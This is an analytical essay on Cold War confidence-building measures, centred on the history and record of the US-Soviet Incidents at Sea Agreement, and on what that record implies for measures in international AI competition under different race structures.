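# Cold War Confidence-Building Measures and What Their Record Implies for AI Competition

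## What confidence-building measures are and what would make one robust

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are arrangements by which rival states share information, give each other notice or follow rules of conduct, so that neither mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack. They do not limit the size of anyone's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most of the well-known ones between 1963 and 1990, including a direct line between their leaders, rules for warships that meet at sea, and advance notice of missile tests and manoeuvres. Several of these arrangements have outlasted the Soviet Union. Governments and researchers now look to them as a model for competition in artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a line for warnings about AI incidents. Part of the appeal is that measures requiring so little of each side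 might work acceptably whatever kind of race AI turns out to be.

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to give notice of major military activities and exchange information about them, as Ioana Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. By then the two superpowers already had such measures in their direct line (1963) and their Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972). The Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Document of 1990 later extended the European measures.

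Official definitions tend to classify confidence-building measures by purpose. The standard one, which Puscas cites, covers "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust, so almost any friendly act could qualify. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs therefore gives a very long list in *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, including caps on the number of weapons in use, demilitarized zones, joint peacekeeping units and sports events for soldiers. The narrower sense, which covers only information, notice and conduct, is more useful for judging a record because it separates measures such as telephone calls from weapons caps, which require a state to give up military strength.

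Confidence-building measures (CBMs) differ fairly clearly from arms limits, verification and alliances. An arms limit restricts what a state may own or field, whereas a CBM concerns what the state tells its rival about its forces, or how its crews behave when they meet the rival's. Verification means checking that a state has kept a promise. Some CBMs include it, as the Stockholm Document did, but many work without inspections. Alliances commit their members to fight on the same side, while CBMs are for states that may end up fighting each other.

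Arms control is rare, according to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing the weaknesses of the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman (2025) summarise this explanation in *The Manhattan Trap*, an essay on the race to build superintelligent AI. CBMs mostly avoid the problem. Notice of a missile test, for example, reveals a date and a splashdown area, most of which the rival's radar would detect within minutes anyway. But asking little of states also has drawbacks. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper*, observes that the voluntary character of CBMs makes them hard to verify and enforce, though it has at times made states more willing to join. The paper adds that CBMs do not resolve the root causes of a conflict.

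### How a false alarm becomes a war

A radar crew that sees an object it cannot identify can make two kinds of error. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and start a war by accident. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, a rule that makes one rarer generally makes the other more common.

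This technical problem becomes dangerous because the rival is making the same calculation. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how a small initial probability of attack can grow as each side takes account of what the other fears. One state might strike because it thinks the other is about to. The other knows this and so has more reason to strike first. The first state knows that too, which gives it still more reason to strike, even though neither wants war. The spiral requires some advantage in striking first, and in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) Schelling judged that the weapons of the preceding fifteen years had increased that advantage and drastically shortened the time for decision.

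How strongly a state reacts to an ambiguous sign also depends on how much damage it could survive. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of the wider problem, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis argued that a state can wait to see what a rival is doing only if it can absorb a surprise attack. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could ignore most disturbances on the Continent. Austria had strong powers all around it, so it had to react early and interfere abroad, which alarmed its neighbours.

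A CBM gives the radar crew information from outside the radar. If the rival announced yesterday that it would fire a test missile from a given site this morning, the crew can treat the launch as a test without relaxing its rules on any other day. This eases the trade-off between the two errors. But a state planning an attack could announce an exercise as cover for it. Puscas lists deception among the common problems of CBMs, along with selective implementation and changes of course after shifts in domestic politics.

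Confidence-building measures do not require goodwill. Schelling wrote that the two superpowers' shared interest in avoiding panic and false alarm "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that they might even need to admit their distrust before they could reach a real understanding. He noted that both air forces already seemed to follow unwritten traffic rules for patrolling bombers. But he also cautioned against taking the value of such arrangements for granted. A satellite that provides reassuring warning one year may help with targeting the next, and a warning network that two rivals build for mutual reassurance may produce too many false alarms. A measure's value depends on its circumstances, which changed a good deal in the sixty years after the Cuban missile crisis.

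### The rivalry from 1962 to 2022

| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis. American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, the US Navy blockaded the island, and after 13 days the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. |
| About 1969 to December 1979 | Détente, an easing of relations that brought summits, the first treaties limiting strategic arms and many of the early CBMs. It ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. |
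| 1979–85 | High tension. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, NATO began to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet delegates walked out of arms talks. |
| 1985–91 | Thaw. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, a treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. |
| From 2014 | First breakdown. Russia annexed Crimea and backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine; NATO suspended practical cooperation with it. |
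| From February 2022 | Second breakdown. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. |

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev improvised the kind of reassurance that confidence-building measures later made routine. Jervis recounts that when Khrushchev signalled he would withdraw the missiles, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet government understood perfectly well that it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first.

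Détente involved beliefs as well as treaties. In 1978, before détente collapsed, Jervis attributed it partly to a change of mind among American decision makers, most of whom had come to think it at least possible that the Soviet Union feared an American attack. The periods in the table therefore differ in how hostile and suspicious the two sides were. It is unclear whether they also differ in what each side stood to gain by racing or holding back.

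### Choosing a policy without knowing the right model

The lesson for AI is harder to draw because people disagree about what sort of competition AI is. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, developed a method for decisions of this kind. It describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to attach to the unknowns, or how to value the outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, the usual procedure of picking the policy that does best under the most likely model amounts to tailoring the policy to a guess.

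Lempert and colleagues propose an alternative, robust decision-making, in which analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well across many models, even if it is the best in none. The analysts assemble as varied a set of plausible futures as possible, then search it for a future in which a candidate policy fails. Each search that finds none strengthens the case for the policy. The search is only as good as the set of futures, so Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters. They also found that robust policies are often adaptive, with near-term steps that later decision makers can revise as they learn more.

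Two yardsticks do most of the work. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields in a given case and what the best policy for that case would have yielded:

regret of policy *j* in future *f* = (best performance of any policy in *f*) − (performance of *j* in *f*)

Regret measures how sorry a decision maker would be, looking back with full knowledge. An acceptability threshold is a fixed minimum that a policy must reach in every case, regardless of the alternatives. Lempert and colleagues compare it to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, the search for an option that is good enough.

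A farmer's choice of seed shows why both are necessary. Suppose a hardy grain yields 6 tonnes in a dry year and 7 in a wet one, while a thirsty grain yields 2 and 10. The hardy grain has a regret of 0 in the dry year and 3 in the wet one, while the thirsty grain has 4 and 0. If the family needs 5 tonnes to live on, only the hardy grain meets that threshold in both years. In a severe drought, the hardy grain might yield 3 tonnes and the thirsty grain 1. The hardy grain would still have no regret, because the alternative would have done worse, but the family would go hungry. A measure for a dangerous arms race could easily be the best one available and still be inadequate.

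Some analysts choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule for climate policy, across 100 model structures from the published literature. The rule has known defects, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out when he described it. Lempert and colleagues note one of these, which is that a single improbable disaster can dominate the ranking. That is a serious worry for AI, where some of the models under consideration include human extinction, and it is a reason to look at how a measure performs in each case before reducing the results to one number.

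*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes applying this approach to the safety policies of leading AI developers, on the grounds that they are strong at controlling what a single company deploys but weak at adapting when conditions outside the company change. For rivalry between states, the most important models are those of the race itself. A measure is structure-robust if it gives acceptable results under every plausible race structure, including the less likely ones. This standard is stricter than that of Lempert and colleagues, who require good performance over a wide range of futures but not necessarily all of them.

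### Four race structures

A race structure is the pattern of what each side in a competition gains or loses by racing or holding back, given what the other does. Four such structures recur in writing about arms and AI.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats autonomous weapons as such a dilemma. If one state builds drone swarms while its rival honours a limit, the builder gets its best outcome, a decisive edge in the air, and the rival gets its worst. If both build, they pay for an arms race and live with a constant risk of misfires. When the game is played only once, the rational move is to race. Jervis pointed out that this no longer follows if the game repeats indefinitely, because a state that cheats now can lose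 the other's cooperation later.

An **assurance game** is also called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters who stay together will catch a stag, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and lose the stag for everyone. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to desert will go for the rabbit, so the obstacle is doubt about the others rather than greed. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, has this form, because the race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democratic government even for the winner. In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those payoffs, a state does better on average by showing restraint if it thinks the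 chance of its rival's restraint is above one in nine. The argument depends on how bad the race would be, and someone who expects a safe and easy victory would assign different payoffs.

**Chicken** models brinkmanship. The worst outcome for both sides is that neither gives way. If two destroyers are steering for the same stretch of water, each captain wants the other to turn but would rather turn than collide. The way to win is to convince the other captain that one's own ship will not turn. The usual tactics, according to Jervis, include pretending not to understand the situation and manipulating the means of communication, so a player can have a motive not to answer the telephone.

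In a **winner-take-all race**, nearly all of the value goes to whoever finishes ahead, even by a small margin. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an idealised version to study how AI models behave as competitors. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race that lasts nine rounds on average. Each earns at most 2.4 a round, or about 22 in a race of average length. The company with more progress at the end takes the whole prize of 100. Only the winner risks losing everything it has made, and that risk depends on its unsafe choices.

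The last structure overlaps with the others because it describes the size of the prize, while they describe how each side ranks the outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Even when the winner takes everything, both states rationally pause if they regard losing control of the AI as bad enough. If they regard it as somewhat less bad, the game becomes a stag hunt. If they regard it as less bad still, a race is the only stable result, especially when the two are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Which of these describes the world depends on how far apart the rivals are, how large the winner's advantage is, how bad losing control would be and how sure anyone can be that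 superintelligence is possible. Nobody has good measurements of any of these factors, and they can change. Jervis made the same point about war in general, arguing that if mutual defection becomes so bad that each side ranks it last, a different game turns into chicken.

States can also misjudge the game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author favoured building after weighing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

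### Three tests of a record

A measure's record needs three tests: legal survival (whether it remains in force), operation (whether the parties still use it), and effect (whether it makes dangerous events rarer or less serious than they would have been without it). Legal survival is the easiest to check and the least informative.

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Arden and Belmark, agree to warn each other two days before any artillery exercise near their border, through duty officers who answer a telephone at all hours. Thirty years later, neither has withdrawn, and both foreign ministries still list the agreement among their treaties in force. But Arden, which sent forty warnings in the first year, has sent none since the eleventh, and Belmark moved its duty officer to other work long ago. Exercises still set off border alerts about four times a year, as they did before the agreement.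 The agreement has survived legally but fails on operation and effect. It survives because withdrawing would cause a diplomatic row and keeping it requires no effort.

Other combinations are harder to interpret. If Arden and Belmark exchanged warnings faithfully for thirty years and the alerts continued at the same rate, the measure would have operated as agreed, but it might have had no effect, or it might have kept worsening relations from doubling the number of alerts. If the alerts fell, the warnings might be the reason, or one army might have moved its guns away from the border to save money. A count of incidents can't show the measure's effect without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Selective implementation makes the record even harder to interpret, because a state can give timely notice of its routine exercises and keep quiet about the alarming ones.

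The test is therefore whether rivals kept using Cold War agreements, and whether the agreements reduced danger, under incentives that really differed from one period to the next. This is more demanding than asking whether the agreements are still in force. If they pass, the next question is whether there is good reason to expect acceptable results from similar measures for AI, regardless of whether the race turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a game of chicken or a winner-take-all contest.

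## The Incidents at Sea Agreement, its rules and its record

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) provides more evidence for the three tests than most Cold War measures do. American and Soviet (later Russian) crews have operated under it since 25 May 1972, through détente, the tension of the early 1980s and the breakdown in relations that began in 2014. Incidents at sea also leave dents, photographs and written protests, so it is easier to establish whether warships kept ramming each other than whether a hotline prevented a war.

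### From spy flights to shouldering

For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the edges of the Soviet Union, and for a time inside its airspace, to photograph bases and find radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one account that puts American losses at more than 200 airmen. American fighters also shot down a Soviet passenger plane in July 1953, in airspace that the United States said was North Korean and the Soviet Union said was Chinese. McKinney (2019) describes the incident in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler, the leading scholar of the agreement.

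Satellites took over much of the reconnaissance from about 1960, and the incidents moved to the sea. McKinney links this shift to July 1960, when the submarine *George Washington* fired a Polaris ballistic missile from under water and gave Soviet planners a reason to take naval power seriously. The Soviets first used intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, whose crews manoeuvred aggressively around American vessels, especially carriers, partly to harass them and partly to get a better look. The trawlers were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to start a battle. That risk grew in the second half of the 1960s, when armed Soviet warships joined in.

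By then the harassment included low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and "shouldering", in which one ship deliberately bumps another. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two of the worst cases. In 1967 (Pedrozo misdates it to May 1968), Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it kept them away from the carrier *Hornet*, which was flying aircraft at the time. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had already made several close passes at the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea on its next approach, killing its entire crew. An officer on a carrier's bridge can't tell whether a bomber coming in low is rehearsing an attack or making one. Each of these maneuvers put someone in the same position as Schelling's radar crew with the seagull, but with less time to decide.

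### Why the Soviet navy came to want rules

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, a few weeks before the *Essex* crash, but the Soviet government did not accept until November 1970. The number of incidents at sea dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low throughout 1969, with no agreement in place, which complicates the case for the agreement. Redden and Saunders count American complaints as one of several causes of the drop. Incidents increased again in 1970, beginning with Okean 70, an exercise in which the Soviet navy deployed more than 200 vessels in several parts of the world.

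Moscow's acceptance of the American offer surprised Washington. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason, though they concede that the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each reason mattered. An incident in the air involved a few aircraft in a known place, under constant direction from ground controllers who had some time to think, but a collision between two crowded fleets could draw in every ship nearby. By 1970 the Soviet navy was also large enough for this to happen almost anywhere. Soviet admirals also worried about their own captains. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that some of the young officers might lack the maturity or ship-handling skill for command, and that this concern explained why Moscow had accepted.

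Both sides also wanted rules of conduct so that they could keep watching each other at less risk. In the 1950s the United States had done most of the close surveillance, so most of the crews exposed to harassment were American. By the late 1960s Soviet intelligence ships and long-range Tu-95 aircraft were working off both American coasts and around American fleets, where American crews could harass them in return. The general thaw in relations also helped. Redden and Saunders cite two smaller reasons from Winkler. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown faster than the navy's ability to protect it around the world, and the Soviet navy stood to gain prestige at home from dealing with the US Navy as an equal. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the prestige mattered a good deal. He recalled that the Americans saw a technical agreement, while the Soviet navy saw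 one that "set their service apart from the rest" (quoted in Winkler, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

By 1970 neither navy was gaining much from the collisions, and both wanted to keep the surveillance that led to them. The negotiators therefore had an easier task than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating, so the agreement's successes are limited evidence about harder cases.

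### The bargain of 1971–72

John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to the first round of talks in Moscow in October 1971. The two sides reached a provisional understanding that met all the major American objectives. They agreed easily, partly because the Soviet delegates were willing to put off subjects Warner had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected them to want something in return at the next round. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Sonnenfeldt (1971) favoured going ahead but asked for a study first, so that the American position would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered a study of, among other things, what rules might mean for American military aircraft flying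 close to Soviet aircraft and ships.

Negotiators settled the text at the second round, in Washington in May 1972, days before President Nixon left for the Moscow summit, where Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the agreement left out rules for encounters between submarines at American insistence. It also set no minimum distance, because the US Navy refused the fixed distances that the Soviet delegation wanted for ships and aircraft. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that the agreement became possible only when the Soviet side gave way on this point, with a promise that the parties could return to it.

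### What the agreement requires

Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the main provisions:

- **Keeping clear.** Ships stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and follow the ordinary international rules for navigation. They do not get in the way of the other side's formations, or of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
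- **Surveillance.** Ships that are watching the other side's vessels keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them.
- **Mock attacks.** Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, which at night would dazzle the people steering.
- **Signals.** Ships announce what they are about to do with agreed signals, including when they are going to launch or land aircraft and when submarines are exercising nearby.
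- **Aircraft.** Pilots use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's aircraft and ships. They make no simulated attacks, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing dangerous near them.
- **Advance notice.** Each side warns mariners by radio, as a rule three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

For ships, much of this restated rules that a merchant captain would already have known. The parties added more in the air. The international convention on civil aviation obliges military aircraft to take care around civilian ones, but it does not tell military pilots how to behave around each other, as Fahey (2017) explains in *Will Russia Dial Back the Incidents at Sea?*

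These rules do not restrict where on the high seas either side may send its ships, and they do not apply in territorial waters. The most serious collisions of the 1980s happened because warships entered disputed coastal zones, where the agreement did not apply.

The agreement does not define "well clear" as a specific distance. It created a committee to consider whether fixed distances were workable, but the parties never adopted any, and the dispute outlasted the Soviet Union. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament's lower house, complained that the agreement still specified no distance of approach. Moss has some sympathy with the Russian side. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and intent is very hard to judge when an attack aircraft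 passes at deck height. Radar and satellite navigation also make distances much easier to measure than they were in 1972. But a fixed distance would push surveillance ships further from the things they want to see, and a captain who wanted to intimidate someone would know exactly how close to sail.

Under Article VIII, the agreement renews automatically every three years, and either party can withdraw on six months' written notice. The parties have widened it twice. In a May 1973 protocol, each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships, and in 1998 the United States and Russia exchanged notes that, by Fahey's account, extended the remaining protections to civilian vessels and aircraft. Other governments copied the model. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's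 *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### How a complaint travels

If a Russian aircraft makes a mock attack on an American destroyer on the high seas, American rules require the navy to report the violation within 15 days, as the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) reminded commanders. A regional naval headquarters then decides whether the event broke the agreement. It must judge this separately from whether the encounter looked safe, because a mock attack from beyond visual range may endanger nobody at the time and still count as a violation. Commanders who are in doubt report the event anyway, and the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer, evaluates it.

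One navy can then raise the complaint with the other in two ways. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés, the naval officers posted at their embassies in each other's capitals, so an American protest goes to the Russian attaché in Washington and a Russian one to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from the two navies also meet privately once a year to review the past year's encounters, and the two countries take turns hosting.

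Both routes go from navy to navy and bypass the foreign ministries. McKinney reports that Winkler considers this essential to the agreement's durability. During the air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s, the two governments had exchanged diplomatic notes and aired their grievances at the United Nations, with mixed results. In his doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, Winkler finds that the naval channels were more successful at changing how crews behaved.

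Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side, did much to set the tone of the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. He told his delegation to show no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it yet. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people how honest Weinel was. The meeting produced the 1973 protocol on non-military ships.

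### From the Yom Kippur War to the Black Sea

Five months later Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers sent a total of nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support their allies. Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between the two navies, "thanks in part to INCSEA", and Winkler's dissertation treats the episode as the agreement's first major test, which it passed. "In part" seems about right. Soviet admirals had feared a chain reaction in exactly this setting, but both governments had strong reasons apart from the agreement to restrain their captains that month.

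The agreement faced its political test in 1980. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, détente was over, and the next review of the agreement was due in Moscow on 12 May. In April, the USS *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, was in the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft violated the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

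Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the argument this set off in the Pentagon. Civilian officials had already considered postponing the review because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations, was now considering postponement too, and on 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the civilians approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

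They did not approve the postponement. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, pointed out that if the United States put off the review, the Soviet Union could claim a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. The U.S. Navy would not have wanted that, having already resisted fixed distances once. Cifrino also argued that it made little sense to cancel the review because of violations, since the review was the place to seek redress for them. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow, discussing the *Harlan County*.

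Cifrino could make this case because the text requires the parties to meet every year. It did not protect the hospitality around the meetings, which the Americans soon cut back. They declined lavish excursions outside Moscow, annoying their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The Americans had taken visiting Soviet officers to New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were still cordial, according to Winkler, and the dissertation reports that they had become the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces.

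The annual meetings also seem to have changed behaviour. Three weeks after the 1983 review, John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped". He added that the Americans had changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviet delegation complained about it. Lehman had no obvious reason, as an official of that administration, to exaggerate the success of an agreement with Moscow, and in his second remark he was admitting that Soviet complaints were sometimes justified.

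On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the South Korean airliner KAL 007 west of Sakhalin Island. When American and Japanese vessels searched the Sea of Japan for wreckage, the Soviet navy tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth later called the episode "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the channel the agreement prescribed. Foley, by then commanding the Pacific Fleet, summarized the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviet side stopped. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviet delegates conciliatory and open about what had happened.

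This is probably the best evidence that the agreement had an effect. Relations were close to their worst and the harassment had already begun, yet it ended after a complaint. But the witnesses are all American. McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's book is that Winkler interviewed or corresponded with nearly every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. As a result, McKinney observes, readers cannot tell whether Soviet officers agreed that their side was usually at fault, or what purpose they thought the incidents served.

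The agreement did not cover the collisions of 12 February 1988. Since 1979 the United States had been sending warships through waters where it considered the coastal state's claims excessive. That day the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's coastal waters if they pose no threat. Two Soviet warships rammed them on purpose. Each government was defending a legal position, and neither side had misread the other.

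The review process still proved useful. At the annual meeting that summer, a Soviet admiral protested that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively. McKinney thinks today's policymakers have the most to learn from this implicit trade.

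### Crimea and after

After the Cold War, the reviews became almost a formality. The navies held one in November 2013. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the navies did not meet that year. A month later, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made twelve high-speed passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea. By November 2014 the European Leadership Network had listed almost 40 potentially dangerous encounters between Russian and Western forces, at sea and in the air, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015). Congress had also restricted cooperation between the two militaries. The navies nevertheless met again in Naples in June 2015.

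Annual meetings then continued for several years. The delegations met in June 2016 and again in July 2017, the second time in Newport, Rhode Island, according to the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017). The U.S. Navy announced that they met in Moscow a year later. They met in Washington in July 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, 49 years to the day after the signing, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

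The reviews continued, as they had in the early 1980s, but Russian aircraft also kept making close passes at American ships and planes. In April 2016, ten months after the Naples talks, two Su-24s made eleven simulated attack runs on the *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and one came within 30 feet of the ship. At the June 2016 review the American delegates told the Russians "that that type of behavior is just not helpful", according to Admiral John Richardson, the navy's chief, quoted in Stars and Stripes (*Navy chief*, 2016). In February 2017 Russian aircraft made low, fast passes over another destroyer, the *Porter*, in the Black Sea. That June a Russian fighter flew within five feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft over the Baltic, and in November, after another review, one came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Lehman's account of 1983, in which a pattern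 of behavior stopped after the Americans raised it, does not fit these years.

Fahey notes that the passes tended to coincide with political events. The first series came just after the annexation, and another came while NATO was considering a build-up in eastern Europe. Fahey leaves open whether the timing was deliberate. If it was, the Russian pilots were sending a signal, and the danger was part of it. A complaints procedure can correct a reckless captain or a habit that nobody in authority cares much about, but it is much less useful when the other government wants the behaviour. Russian officials had complaints too, including that a NATO fighter had buzzed the defence minister's plane over the Baltic.

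Much less is certain about the period since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The American instruction on reporting dates from 8 March 2022, twelve days into the war. It told commands that they had been underreporting incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the American position at the annual consultations. The US Navy evidently still regarded the agreement as binding and expected to hold another review. On the agreement's fiftieth anniversary that May, Winkler wrote that the war could justify withdrawal from several of the agreements between Russia and Western navies, but that their negotiators had had such times in mind. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) said it was unclear how well the existing mechanisms would cope. In the month it was published, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea,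 forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. These sources do not establish whether the two navies have held a review since 2021.

### From a hundred incidents a year to forty

People who cite INCSEA as a success often say that incidents fell from about 100 a year to about 40. Pedrozo dates the fall to two years after the agreement took effect, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral who wanted the United States to sign a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo opposed that idea but still accepted the number, which is slight evidence that the figure is right. McVadon was writing 37 years after the signing, so the figure must have an earlier origin, perhaps a navy tally. Pedrozo does not say which year had "one hundred" incidents, what counted as an incident, or who did the counting.

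The counts depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Bogart writes in a review of *Incidents at Sea* that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters in a book that covers 1945 to 2016. At 100 a year, that many would occur in two and a half years, so the tally behind the famous figure must include many minor events that a historian would leave out. The totals don't show whether serious incidents fell by more than 60 per cent or by less. The counts also depend on crews reporting incidents, and the US Navy was still struggling to get them to do so fifty years after the signing. The agreement may itself have changed reporting, either by giving officers a reason to record small violations or by making them more relaxed about close encounters.

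Even an accurate count of incidents would not show whether the agreement caused the decline. Winkler, as summarised by Moss, attributes the incidents of the 1960s to the Soviet naval build-up, American involvement in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two fleets. The United States pulled its forces out of Vietnam in early 1973, and détente was near its height between 1972 and 1974. Both changes would have reduced friction at sea in those years without any agreement, and the lull of 1969 shows that the number of incidents could fall a long way for other reasons.

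The 1980s are more informative because the other causes went into reverse. Détente had ended, and changes in American policy and strategy were bringing the two fleets into closer contact again. If peace in Vietnam and the political thaw alone had improved behaviour at sea, the bad habits of the 1960s should have returned, but they mostly did not. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents had become far less frequent than before the agreement, according to a Federation of American Scientists summary of it. Winkler's dissertation likewise describes the two sides' behaviour in that period as correct and professional, with small exceptions. In the spring of 1985, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones titled an article on INCSEA *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

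This still doesn't prove that the agreement worked, because Soviet captains had fifteen more years of experience by then, and the admirals who had worried about them in 1970 had their own reasons to train them better. But general trends don't easily explain why a harasser would stop after a complaint, as one did in 1983, so specific cases like this are better evidence for the agreement than the famous number is.

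### Scoring the agreement

INCSEA passes the test of legal survival for at least its first half-century, though only a deliberate act by one of the parties could have made it fail. Its results on the other two tests vary by period.

| Period | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–79 | Reviews from 1973 | Probably positive, but détente and the end of the Vietnam War pushed the same way |
| 1980–89 | Reviews continued through the worst of the tension; both sides changed practices after complaints | Strongest evidence of benefit, on the high seas only |
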